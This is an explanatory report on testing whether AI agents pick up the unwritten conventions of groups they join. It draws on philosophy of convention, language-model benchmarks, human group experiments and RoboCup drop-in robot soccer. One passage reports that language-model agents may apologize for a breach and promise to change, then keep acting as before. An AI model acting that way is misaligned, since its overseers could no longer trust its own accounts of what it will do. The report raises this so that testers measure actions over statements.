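# Evaluating whether AI agents adapt to the local conventions of groups they join

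## What a convention is and how to test whether a newcomer follows it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as steering a robot, playing a game or posting messages. Many agents work alongside humans or other agents. The groups they join already have habits about who speaks first, how long a reply should be or which side of a corridor to walk on, and members rarely write these down. Researchers in robotics, game-playing AI and, more recently, language models (the text-predicting programs behind chatbots) have built tests of whether an agent can pick up such habits and act on them. In these tests, the newcomer is the agent that joins the group, and the established members are those already in it.

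### Conventions, norms and sanctions

Most later writers on convention start from the philosopher David Lewis's analysis in *Convention* (1969). Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people do better by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants. Neither cares which, so each gets a payoff of 1 if they pick the same one and 0 if they don't.

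Lewis defines a convention as a self-sustaining solution to a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms to some regularity and expects the others to conform. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and each prefers that everyone conform if all but one already do. There is also a rival regularity, incompatible with the first, that each would prefer everyone to follow if all but one already did. All of this must be common knowledge, so everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The convention sustains itself because each person prefers to conform when the others do. For example, if everybody else drives on the right, a driver who wants to avoid a crash has good reason to drive on the right too. The convention is also arbitrary, because driving on the left would have worked just as well.

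Critics have disputed nearly every clause, including the requirements of common knowledge and that almost everyone conform. Neither is easy to check in a group of AI agents. For testing, it is enough to use a looser definition, in which a convention is a regular way of acting that members follow because the others do, even though another way would have worked as well.

A norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour that members enforce by reacting to breaches. A sanction is any reaction that leaves the person who broke the norm worse off, from open correction to silence or exclusion. Self-interest is enough to make a member follow a convention once the others do, but it often isn't enough for a norm of cooperation, because someone who expects everybody else to cooperate may gain by quietly not doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher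 Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people comply with a norm when they believe that enough others comply and that enough others expect them to comply and may punish them if they don't.

Lewis thought conventions would tend to become norms, because people disapprove when someone acts against everyone's preferences, including the offender's own. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, since rational agents could maintain a convention without ever enforcing it. Gilbert's possibility is the one for test designers to plan for. If nobody reacts to breaches, a newcomer can learn only from the members' behaviour and its own failed attempts at coordination. Members' reactions, when they occur, provide further evidence, but it is often poor. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that human groups tend to sanction by silence, avoidance or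 exclusion, which don't show the offender which rule was at issue. People also follow some norms even when nobody could catch them breaking them, so a test that counts only sanctioned behaviour as normative misses some normative behaviour.

A regularity in a group is not a convention if the environment alone explains it, as when all the animals in a dry landscape drink at one water source. Anagnou and Salge (2026) give this example in *In Search of Machine Normativity* and propose running the group many times from similar starting conditions to see whether it sometimes settles on a different behaviour. They also cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, where almost everyone within a village shared the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. A newcomer could not work out the local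 split from knowledge of farming alone.

### Ten members and a greeting

In a small game, ten members meet in pairs, each member meeting every other. At each meeting, both choose to bow or wave, and each scores 1 if their greetings match and 0 if they don't. All ten bow, so each averages 1 per meeting. They would have averaged the same if they had all waved.

Suppose an eleventh agent joins and waves at everyone. It matches nobody, so it scores 0. Each established member now has ten partners, nine of whom bow, so the member's average falls from 1 to 0.9. If the newcomer instead bows with probability *p*, it has an expected score of *p*, and each established member has an expected score of (9 + *p*)/10. A newcomer that tosses a coin at every meeting to choose between bowing and waving therefore gets about 0.5 and leaves the others with about 0.95.

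The mismatch lasts until the newcomer changes, because the established members have no reason to switch. A member who switched to waving would match the newcomer but stop matching the other nine, dropping from 0.9 to 0.1. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes a five-agent game with the same feature, in which four agents can still settle stably on B if the fifth can only choose A.

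An agent could practise the greeting game against copies of itself a million times, learn that it does better by matching, and still wave when it joins a group that greets differently. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of self-driving cars, which might learn in simulation never to hit one another and yet drive on the wrong side of the road in the society they enter. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, states in which no one gains by changing course alone. The task doesn't determine which one a particular society uses, so the agent has to learn that from the group. In the greeting game a single glance is enough, but the conventions of most real groups are harder to learn.

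### Where adaptation can fail

A newcomer has to notice that a convention exists. In *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), language models read a group chat whose members follow an unstated habit, then write the next message. One version of the instructions mentioned that there might be a repeated local pattern, without naming it. With that hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 36.8% to 84.2%, which suggests that the model could work out most of the habits but had not been using the chat as evidence about how to reply. GPT-5.5's score rose only from 34.2% to 36.8%. Either the hint was too faint to help, or the model had trouble with a later step, such as identifying the convention or following it.

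A newcomer that notices a pattern must then infer the rule behind it, and a few observations usually fit several rules. If it has seen members bow only to people older than themselves, "bow to everyone" and "bow to your elders" may both fit.

A newcomer must also distinguish the group's convention from the habits of individuals. Suppose all ten members of a group bow, and one of them also taps the table while bowing. A newcomer that bows and taps has over-imitated, that is, copied behaviour that neither the task nor the group's rules require. Counting how many members do each will often show which is the convention. But if every member happens to tap and nobody minds when someone doesn't, only the members' reactions can show that tapping is optional. Wynn and colleagues measure over-imitation as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copies any such habit, whether or not it has also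 found the real rule.

The newcomer then has to act on what it has inferred. Anagnou and Salge warn that language-model agents may respond to a sanction by apologizing and promising to change, then go on as before. They would therefore measure what agents do and disregard what they say about it. An agent may also have the rule right but be unable to carry it out, for example because the rule involves counting and the agent counts badly.

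Last, the newcomer has to follow the convention in situations it hasn't seen. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a newcomer run errands in simulated cafés, shops and similar places. The other agents follow a hidden rule, and breaches draw a visible sanction. After a learning period, the researchers freeze the newcomer's stated belief about the rule and test the newcomer again, in the same place and on a floor plan it has never visited. Claude Opus 5 finished its errands without a breach in 55.3% of trials on the familiar floor plan and 51.3% on new ones, so most of what it had learned transferred.

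A tester can probe these five stages, but they needn't correspond to separate events inside the agent, which might copy a bow without representing any rule. An overall score doesn't show which stages an agent fails at. An agent that passes each stage nine times in ten, independently, succeeds about 59% of the time. So does an agent that always passes four of them and passes the remaining one 59% of the time. Improving these two agents would require quite different work.

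### Ruling out a lucky default

Suppose the newcomer bows and scores 1. It may have learned to bow from the ten members, or it may bow wherever it goes. An agent's default behaviour is what it does when it has no evidence about the group. If that default matches the local convention, the agent passes the test without adapting.

Language models are polite, sympathetic and inclined to elaborate by default. In a group that comforts anyone who shares bad news, a model can therefore pass the test without taking in any of the earlier conversation. Winiarek and colleagues contrast such a group with one where members respond to the same news with a dry acknowledgement. Comfort is out of place there, so a model that offers sympathy anyway fails.

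The most direct control is to put the same agent into groups with opposite conventions. In the greeting game, three kinds of newcomer would come out like this on average:

| Newcomer | Its score among bowers | Its score among wavers | Members' average, bowers | Members' average, wavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bows | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Does what the members do | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

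Testers who observe an agent only in a group that bows can't tell whether it always bows or adapts to the group. They also need to test it in a group that doesn't bow and report the two scores separately, because the average alone can't distinguish an agent that always bows from one that decides by coin toss.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) formalises the idea by calling an actor convention sensitive if changing the precedents in its memory would change its behaviour. For example, if every remembered bow were replaced with a wave, the actor should become more likely to wave and less likely to bow. In the paper's context-dependent version, the likelihood of waving also rises with the share of precedents replaced. This suggests a finer test than comparing two opposed groups, though it would take more trials. The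 tester could vary how many of the ten members wave and see whether the newcomer's behaviour changes with the number. In either design, the groups should differ only in the convention, because otherwise the newcomer might be responding to something else.

A simpler control, which also works for conventions with no natural opposite, is to remove the demonstrations and see what the agent does. To build their test set, Winiarek and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview each final message without the demonstrations of the group's habit, and discarded any scenario in which the model followed the habit anyway. They screened with only one model, so a model with different defaults could still pass some of the remaining scenarios by luck. Running the no-demonstration version on every model under test would reveal this. Testers can also make a lucky match less likely by enforcing an arbitrary rule with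 no practical purpose, which the agent is unlikely to have known beforehand.

Testing an agent that doesn't know the rule shows how far a newcomer could get on task competence alone, with no social learning. Li and colleagues use a route planner that takes the shortest path and ignores the hidden rule. They built each trial so that the shortest path breaks the rule, so the planner completes every errand but its rate of success without a breach is 0%. If the planner had scored 30%, a language model's score of 40% would have been very little evidence of social learning.

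A low score can also mislead, because the newcomer may have failed to learn the rule, or learned it and failed to follow it. In a known-rule control, evaluators separate these cases by telling the agent the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol did its errands without breaking the rule in 44.0% of Li and colleagues' trials when it had to discover the rule, and in 90.7% when they stated it. So about 47 of the 56 points by which it fell short of a perfect score came from not knowing the rule, and 9 from difficulty in following it. The control cannot show whether the agent had trouble with noticing, inferring, or distinguishing rules from habits, because stating the rule removes the need for all three.

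### What to measure

Reward is easy to compare across agents, but a newcomer can earn a high reward while behaving badly. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of simulated multi-agent games, uses the average reward of the agents under test as its main measure. It does so both in visitor mode, where unfamiliar co-players outnumber those agents, and in resident mode, where the agents under test are the majority. In Li and colleagues' setup, the newcomer's reward at each step is its task reward minus a fixed penalty, λ, if it draws a sanction. If following the rule would reduce its task reward by more than λ, the newcomer maximises its reward by breaking the rule and accepting the penalty. Breaches therefore need to be counted separately, and Li and colleagues' main score credits a trial only if the newcomer finishes both its errands without a breach.

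An average also hides how quickly a newcomer adjusts. A newcomer that waves in its first five meetings and bows in the next five averages 0.5, which is also the coin-tosser's expected score, but only the first newcomer has adapted. Distinguishing them requires a record of their behavior over time. Li and colleagues have the newcomer write down its current belief about the rule at every step, so they can compare its beliefs with its breaches as both change.

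An evaluation can also measure how the newcomer affects the established members. Agapiou and colleagues propose the co-players' average reward as a secondary measure, because harm to simulated co-players may indicate later harm to people. Li and colleagues record how many steps the other agents need to reach their own goals. Average harm per member needs careful interpretation because it shrinks as the group grows. If a newcomer keeps waving in a group that bows, each member loses 0.1 in a group of ten and only 0.01 in a group of a hundred, although the number of failed greetings rises from ten to a hundred.

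## How people learn the conventions of a group they join

Psychologists placed people in groups with invented conventions decades before anyone did the same with AI agents. Their experiments give some idea of how quickly a capable newcomer adapts and how much the group loses in the meantime.

### Taking over the group's answers

A stationary point of light in a dark room appears to move, and people who watch it disagree about how far. This illusion, the autokinetic effect, is useful for studying groups because there is no true distance to report, so people rely on one another's answers. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used it to test whether an arbitrary answer could persist after the people who introduced it had left. According to *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976), participants left to themselves estimated the movement at about 4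 inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted confederates who said 15 or 16 inches.

In one version, three confederates and one real participant called out their estimates together. After each round, or "generation", a new participant replaced one member of the group, starting with the confederates, so no confederates remained by the fourth generation. Exaggerated estimates outlasted the last confederate by several generations, but in every version they fell sharply towards 4 inches, and extra confederates made little clear difference. Jacobs and Campbell attributed this fall to each newcomer guessing somewhat lower than the people they had learned from. For example, an 11-inch exaggeration would shrink to under 4 inches in ten generations if each generation reduced it by a tenth.

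MacNeil and Sherif thought Jacobs and Campbell's planted answer had failed partly because it was so rigid. Jacobs and Campbell's confederates kept their estimates within one inch, while natural estimates range over about 7 inches. In MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, the confederates' estimates also ranged over 7 inches, centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. The participants were male high-school students in groups of four, and each gave 30 estimates per generation.

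| Generation | 12-inch norm: newcomer's estimates within range | 12-inch norm: group mean (inches) | 18-inch norm: newcomer's estimates within range | 18-inch norm: group mean (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three confederates present | 99% | 11.8 | 95% | 17.4 |
| One confederate present | 95% | 11.8 | 69% | 16.9 |
| First without confederates | 93% | 11.2 | 55% | 15.9 |
| Fourth without confederates | 70% | 9.9 | 5% | 8.2 |
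| Eighth without confederates | 25% | 7.3 | 0% | 6.5 |

Groups that never had a confederate averaged between about 4 and 6 inches. A newcomer sitting with three confederates adopted a figure about three times as large within 30 estimates. With only two groups per condition, the exact speed of decay is uncertain, but the 18-inch norm clearly collapsed sooner than the 12-inch one.

These estimates aren't a pure case of convention, because what people saw pulled them towards one answer. MacNeil and Sherif also describe an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971) that comes closer. Three people who couldn't communicate each chose a number from 0 to 10, trying to make the three numbers add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would have worked. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it for all 11 generations, although others were just as easy. Groups that started with a difficult one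 had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. However, the experimenters told each newcomer the procedure, much as in a known-rule control, so the experiment tested whether people keep a rule they know and didn't test how they would discover it.

A test with a single newcomer would miss this kind of drift. In the 12-inch groups, the first newcomer to join without any confederates present kept 93% of estimates within the range, which looks like a pass, but after seven more replacements the figure was 25%.

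### When two groups' codes meet

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) gave two students the same 16 pictures of offices. One student, the manager, knew which eight pictures the experimenters had chosen and in what order, and had to get the other, the employee, to pick them out. Both earned more the faster they finished, so misunderstandings cost them both money. They swapped roles every round for 20 rounds.

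Each pair developed a private code. One pair began by describing a picture at length as two men and a woman looking at graphs on two computers, and ended up calling it just "PowerPoint". Other pairs named the same picture after the smiling woman or a hunching man. One pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because somebody in it looked like a professor whose class they were taking. The average time per round fell from 249 seconds at the start to 48 in round 20.

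Then one pair took over another. For ten more rounds, a manager described the pictures to their old partner and an employee from the other pair at the same time. Across 11 such mergers, the average time rose to 130 seconds in the first round. It fell to an average of 61 seconds over the last five rounds, still slower than the 52 seconds the separate pairs had averaged in their last five. Five control groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs, so the extra listener doesn't explain the slowdown.

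The new employee took 146, 143 and 130 seconds in the first three rounds after the merger, and the familiar employee took 114, 111 and 119. By the fourth round both took about 80 seconds. The new employee therefore needed three rounds, or 24 descriptions, to catch up with the familiar one.

The familiar employee already knew the manager's code but still took roughly twice as long as before the merger. Everybody depended on the same manager, who had to stop and explain, whereas in the greeting game a member loses out only when meeting the newcomer. One manager spent close to a minute trying to describe a picture that the old pair called "coffee mugs". The new employee, who knew it as "cupboard in back", found it and asked whether there was a cupboard. The manager, by then annoyed, said to look for the coffee mugs.

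Before the merger, participants looked at both pairs' past times and predicted the merged group's average time. The mean prediction was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of 43 people were too optimistic. Afterwards they tended to blame one another. Employees who had changed managers rated the old one 6.7 out of 9 for ability at the task and the new one 4.8. Employees who had kept their manager rated the newcomer below that manager, 6.2 against 7.3, even though they recognised that the newcomer had the harder job. Human group members will probably show the same bias when they rate an AI newcomer, so a low rating may reflect conflicting codes more than a lack of ability.

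### One partner's habit or everyone's

A person who has learned how one member of a group talks has to decide how much of it to expect from the next, as the manager did after the merger when judging whether "PowerPoint" would mean anything to a stranger. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of doing this. Someone who pools all the evidence, ignoring who said what, expects every new person to talk like the last one. That may be good enough when partners are anonymous, as in some experiments where people settle on names for faces. Someone who learns about each partner separately never confuses them, but starts from nothing with every stranger and so never learns the group's convention.

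Hawkins and colleagues argue that people do something in between, and model it with a hierarchical Bayesian account. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of several possibilities and, after each observation, shifts probability towards those that predicted it best. A hierarchical learner does this both for what the current partner means by a word and for how meanings vary across the community. A conversation with one partner provides strong evidence about that partner but only weak evidence about everyone else. The learner then uses its beliefs about the community as its starting assumption about the next stranger.

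A stripped-down case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a picture has two possible names, A and B, and each member always uses one of them. The newcomer doesn't know what share of the community uses A, and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After meeting *n* partners, of whom *k* used A, the newcomer should give the next stranger this chance of using A:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Before meeting anyone, the newcomer sees a 1/2 chance that the next stranger will say A. That chance rises to 2/3 after one partner who says A, 3/4 after two and 4/5 after three. The newcomer is certain that partners who have already said A will say it again. If the third partner says B instead, the newcomer uses B with that partner from then on, but the chance that the next stranger will say A falls only slightly, from 3/4 to 3/5.

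How fast the newcomer learns depends on how uniform they think groups usually are. Someone who expects nearly everyone in a group to use the same name, without knowing which, might use (*k* + 0.1)/(*n* + 0.2) instead. One partner who says A then raises their estimate to 11/12, while the open-minded newcomer needs ten such partners to reach that figure. But if the first person they meet happens to be the odd one out, the confident newcomer will be misled more than the open-minded one.

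To test the account, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people online and put them into 23 groups of four. Working in pairs, people described abstract figures to each other in a chat box. Each pair completed 16 trials with four figures and got feedback after every trial, and people switched partners until they had worked with everyone in their group. Descriptions shrank by about a sixth at each repetition with the same partner and grew by about half when the partner changed (fractions are converted from the paper's logarithmic scale). But the opening description to each new partner was nearly a fifth shorter than the opening description to the previous one. People who treated all partners alike would have had no reason to return to longer descriptions, while those who treated each partner entirely separately would have started at full length each time.

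The researchers acknowledge that practice could also explain the shorter openings, since people may get better at describing figures. Their best evidence against this is that descriptions became more alike within a group, even between members who weren't currently paired, while different groups settled on different descriptions. That measure is fairly loose, because it counts two descriptions as matching if they share a single word other than common ones such as "the". A more basic limitation for this report is that all four members of a group began as strangers and built the convention together, so nobody joined an established group.

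### Copying what isn't needed

Children face a harder version of this problem, because they often can't tell whether something an adult does is useful, required or just a quirk. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe the usual experiment. A child watches an adult get a reward through a series of actions, one of which is unnecessary, such as tapping a box before opening it. When their turn comes, most children copy the unnecessary action too. If a puppet then leaves it out, children often tell the puppet, unprompted, that it has made a mistake.

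*Over-imitation*, a review by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, notes that adults over-imitate too. Children may wrongly believe that the useless action helps, or copy it automatically even though they know it doesn't. Or they may think this is how such things are done. The complaints to the puppet support the last explanation, since a child who copied automatically would have little reason to object when someone else didn't.

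*Rational over-imitation* (Keupp, Bancken and colleagues, 2016) found that preschoolers copied useless actions less often when doing so wasted materials. That is hard to reconcile with automatic copying. It doesn't settle whether the children thought the actions were useful or thought they were proper, because they could have skipped a wasteful action in either case.

Children don't always copy the majority either. Evans and colleagues (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a useless action in front of children aged 4 to 6. The children tended to copy the majority, except when the majority performed the useless action.

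Later work complicates the finding that children copy less when they lose something by it. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2023), children could use building materials to make a tower or to get marshmallows. When an adult had presented the actions as serving an explicit goal, children kept copying them even at a significant material loss, and some put finishing the tower ahead of the reward. Whether such losses reduce copying therefore seems to depend on what the child thinks the activity is for, and there is no single human rate of over-imitation to score a machine against. Children still differ from the language models in Wynn and colleagues' experiments, which kept copying needless habits even when the researchers explicitly penalised it.

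Dropping a burdensome action is sensible only if the group doesn't care about it. In the standard procedure, no group expects the child to perform the action, so the experiments don't show whether children would keep up a burdensome and useless action that others enforced. A test of normative competence needs to include both a burdensome habit that nobody minds the newcomer dropping and an equally burdensome rule that members enforce.

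### Months and years in a community

Laboratory groups last an hour or two, but in *No Country for Old Members*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues (2013) followed people through their whole membership of two beer-review forums, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer. Archives published by SNAP, a Stanford research group, indicate the forums' scale, though the study's sample may differ. The BeerAdvocate archive has about 1.6 million reviews by 33,000 users, and the RateBeer archive (*Web data*) has 2.9 million by 40,000.

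The researchers measured how far a user's writing was from the community's each month. They built a simple statistical model of each month's posts, which assigns a probability to each word given the one before. They then calculated the cross-entropy of a user's post under the model for the same month, which is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities of its words. The less predictable the post is under the model, the greater the distance. If the model gave every word in a post a probability of 1/64, the distance would be 6 bits per word, and at 1/128 it would be 7. Because the model is rebuilt every month, a user whose writing stays the same can still grow more distant if the rest of the community's language changes.

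New users of the forum first moved closer to the community's current language and took up its innovations. Later they stopped adapting, and the distance grew again. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, notes that the turning point depended on how long the user would end up staying. According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a linguist's summary of the study, it typically came a third of the way through a user's membership, whether that lasted one year or ten. The researchers could use the pattern early in a user's time there to help predict how long the user would stay. That doesn't mean that ceasing to adapt makes people leave, since losing interest in the forum could cause both.

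*All Who Wander* (2015), however, found no such drift when it applied a similar measure to people active in many communities. When the measure included frequent content words, these users kept moving closer to each community's language. Those who later left a community imitated its language better than those who stayed, so imitation is evidently a poor sign of commitment. The paper also warns that communities with larger vocabularies can produce larger distances for statistical reasons, so comparing a newcomer's scores across forums can mislead.

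Writing in the local style usually requires no sacrifice, but contributing to a common project does. *Social norm dynamics and cooperation in changing groups*, a review of studies in which membership changes, finds that newcomers tend to cooperate less than established members at first and then move towards the established level. Their sense of belonging and their adherence to the group's norms sometimes lag behind their behaviour. Newcomers may contribute less at first because they don't yet know how much the others give, or because they prefer to keep their money until they see what happens to people who don't contribute. The review describes the literature as limited, so the size of the initial gap and the time it takes to close shouldn't be used as benchmarks for AI agents.

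### Comparing people with AI agents

Ratios make it easier to compare people with language models, because the human experiment measures seconds spent finding pictures and the model's score is the share of errands it finishes without a breach. In Weber and Camerer's experiment, pairs cut their time by 201 seconds over 20 rounds, from 249 to 48. Merged groups started at 130 seconds, 119 faster than complete beginners, so they kept about 59% of the improvement. An evaluator could calculate the same fraction for an agent that learns one group's code and then moves to another. Adding a condition in which an experienced pair gets 16 new pictures would show how much of the 59% came from being good at the game in general, and how much from phrases that happened to work for a stranger.

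The design used by Hawkins and colleagues would also work well for testing AI agents. An agent would meet several members of one community in turn, and the evaluator would look at its opening move with each member, before that member had given it any feedback. If the agent is learning the convention, it should open more like a local each time, and it should still adjust when a particular member turns out to be different. Most tests score a newcomer's behaviour over a whole episode, so an agent that adapts quickly to each partner can score well without learning anything about the group.

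The human participants had some advantages that an AI agent may lack. They shared a language and a culture with the group they joined, and most had spent their lives joining groups. Weber and Camerer's new employees could interrupt and ask questions, and their managers earned more by helping them. An agent that gets no help and has only a few transcripts to learn from has a harder task, so a worse score wouldn't show that it learns less well from the same evidence. A language model may also have an advantage over people, because it may well have read about abstract figures that people call ice skaters and martini glasses. Reusing the published materials would then test its memory as well as its ability to adapt.

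The safest way to compare people with an agent is to give both the same test, as Li and colleagues did with NormGym. Both also need to get the same information and the same number of attempts, and the people should be familiar with the kind of task but new to the rule.

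## Robots placed in unfamiliar soccer teams

A person who joins a pick-up soccer game alone knows how to play soccer but not how the others play it, and abroad may not share a language with them. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged other researchers to build robots and software that could adapt to unfamiliar teammates as well as people do. Such a robot would go in goal if it noticed that the team had no goalkeeper, and would go to the ball more often if its teammates were weak.

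### The problem and a way to score it

They named the problem ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. It could arise when rescue robots from several countries meet at an earthquake site, or when a new program has to work with an old one that nobody can change anymore.

In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) set out the usual assumptions about an agent joining an unfamiliar team. The agent can't agree on roles or train with its teammates before the task begins. It can't reprogram them, though its actions may influence theirs. They all share an objective. A teammate may also have its own aims, like a striker whose contract rewards goals, as long as these don't conflict with the shared objective. Every teammate has some skill useful for the task.

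Stone and colleagues also proposed a procedure for comparing two candidate agents, here X and Y. The tester needs a pool of possible teammates, a set of tasks (in soccer, matches against various opponents) and a numerical score for the whole team, such as goal difference. The steps are:

1. Pick a task at random.
2. Draw a team of two or more from the pool, accepting only teams whose expected score on the task reaches a set minimum.
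3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put X in the empty place, run the task and add the team's score to X's total.
5. Put Y in the same place, run the same task and add the team's score to Y's total.
6. Repeat, and prefer the candidate with the higher total.

X and Y know the kind of task and the range of possible teammates, but not which ones they are about to meet.

Testing both candidates with the same teams removes much of the luck. Suppose X wins by 3 goals with a strong team and loses by 1 with a weak one, while Y, in the same positions on those teams, wins by 2 and loses by 3. X's total goal difference is 2 and Y's is −1, so X ranks higher. If the tester had placed X only on the weak team and Y only on the strong one, Y would have ranked higher, with 2 to X's −1.

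The totals don't show whether either candidate adapted, since X may simply run faster. The procedure also doesn't require the other members to have played together before, so the team may have no local conventions for a newcomer to learn.

### The drop-in competition

In the Standard Platform League of RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, every team uses the same humanoid robot, the NAO, so the teams compete mainly on software. Teams of five robots play soccer without human control. Normally one laboratory programs all five, but in 2013 the league added drop-in games, for which the organisers mixed robots from different laboratories. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) covers the first three years of these games, which included 38 games and 56 entries from 30 organisations.

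In 2014 and 2015 the organisers planned for all ten robots in a game to come from different laboratories. They announced the line-ups between half an hour and several hours before each game and asked the laboratories not to coordinate. The robots had to choose their own roles, and the first to enter its own penalty area counted as the goalkeeper. They could exchange wireless messages in a standard format, with information such as their position, where they saw the ball and, from 2014, what role they intended to play.

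Each robot played only six to eight games a year, too few to judge it reliably by goal difference. Even in a simulated league, where games are easier to run, organisers had to play about half of all possible pairings of line-ups before the goal differences stabilised. Goal difference also gives everyone on a team the same credit, including a robot that stayed on the sideline. The organisers therefore added human judges and told them to look for teamwork and disregard individual skill.

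In 2013 three judges scored each robot from 0 to 10. In 2014 six judges used a scoring list: up to 4 points for a sensible pass, up to 3 for receiving one, minus 2 for pushing a teammate, and between −10 and 10 for taking part in the half. In 2015 the organisers simplified the list, counted the judges' score double, and replaced goal difference with points for a win or draw.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
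|---|---|---|---|
| Robots ranked | 6 | 23 | 27 |
| Games | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Correlation between judges' ranking and ranking by results | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between drop-in ranking and ranking in the main competition | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings agreed perfectly. The 2013 figures rest on only six robots. In 2014, the correlation was 0.36, so one ranking accounted for about 13% of the variation in the other. Genter and colleagues conclude that the judges were measuring a distinct quality. They may be right, but two noisy measures of the same quality would also disagree, and both of these were noisy. Some laboratories told their judges about the job shortly before the game, and judges were often confused about when to award points. Checking how closely judges agreed with one another about the same robot would help to show which explanation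 is correct.

Combining the scores also caused problems. In 2014 the organisers gave the robot with the worst judges' average 0 points and the best 100, and scaled the others proportionally in between. One robot missed most of its games and averaged −15.6, far below the next worst at −8.0. As a result, the robot from Chile, which averaged −4.5 against the winner's 4.7, still got 55 points. It would have got 28 if that robot had been excluded.

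### What went wrong on the field

Some robots never appeared, and others sent messages that were wrong, often because they had lost track of where they were on the field. Many laboratories responded by programming their robots to distrust teammates. Of the 17 that described their 2014 strategy, eight said they didn't accept everything teammates sent. In 2015 the organisers barred robots that sent no valid messages, but seven of 23 laboratories still ignored every message their robots received. The German team B-Human had a better solution, in which its robot compared each teammate's reports of the ball with its own observations and trusted the teammate once the two had agreed several times within a certain period.

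Few robots tried to pass. Five of the 2015 entries just looked for the ball and kicked it towards the opponents' goal. In 2014 some laboratories kept their robots out of goal because they thought a goalkeeper would earn fewer points from the judges, and more robots played in goal after the scoring changed. An evaluator who sees a robot avoid a role therefore can't assume that it failed to notice the role was unfilled.

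A robot could also do well while paying little attention to its teammates. NTU RoboPAL, from Taiwan, used no messages from teammates and simply found the ball and kicked it, yet it came fifth of 27 in 2015. Software that was good at soccer didn't guarantee good results with unfamiliar teammates. The laboratory that won the main competition in both 2014 and 2015 came ninth in the drop-in competition both years.

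Each year the five best drop-in robots formed a team and played the main champion. In 2014 they lost 4–2, a respectable result against a team that had conceded one goal in seven games. In 2015 they lost 5–0, and several of them kept going for the ball at the same time. The organisers suggest that these robots had succeeded by being wary of poor teammates and couldn't adjust to good ones. One game is weak evidence, but if the organisers are right, it would be a clear example of a default behaviour that suits one group and fails in another.

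Programmers probably did much of the adapting in their laboratories between tournaments. Four of the top five entrants in 2014 had already played in a trial drop-in competition in Germany, where their programmers could see how other entrants' robots behaved and change their own code. Every robot on a drop-in team was a newcomer, so the competition tested how robots new to each other organise themselves, not whether one robot could learn the habits of an established team.

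### Guessing what kind of teammate it is

The standard method for choosing actions in ad hoc teamwork starts from a list of types. A type is a complete description of how a teammate might behave, in the form of a program that takes what has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, describe the general form. The agent starts with a belief in each type, expressed as a probability, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

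new belief in a type = (old belief × probability the type gave to the observed action) / (sum of the same product over all types)

It then plays a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs. The full method plans several steps ahead, so it can also favour an action because the teammate's reaction would be informative.

Suppose a newcomer and one teammate are equally close to a loose ball. The team scores 1 if exactly one of them goes for it, and 0 if both or neither do. The newcomer assigns equal probability to three types of teammate. It then sees the teammate go for two loose balls in a row.

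| Type | Chance of going for a loose ball | Belief at the start | After the first ball | After the second ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.757 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.234 |
| Holder | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.009 |

For the first ball, the products are 0.300, 0.167 and 0.033, which add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the new beliefs. At the start, the newcomer put the chance that the teammate would go at 50%, so it had no reason to prefer either action. After two balls, the chance is 0.757 × 0.9 + 0.234 × 0.5 + 0.009 × 0.1, or about 80%. The newcomer now holds back, because holding back has an expected score of 0.8 and going for the ball has 0.2.

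Albrecht and colleagues show that the agent's predictions eventually become correct if the teammate's true type is on the list, doesn't change, and was given some probability at the start. But suppose the teammate goes for every loose ball in its own half and none in the other. None of the three types depends on where the ball is, so the true type isn't on the list. After ten loose balls in each half, the teammate has gone for ten of the 20. That record is about 27,000 times as probable for a coin-tosser as for a chaser or a holder, so the newcomer is more than 99.9% sure that its teammate tosses a coin. It averages 0.5 whatever it does, while a newcomer that knew the real rule would score 1 every time.

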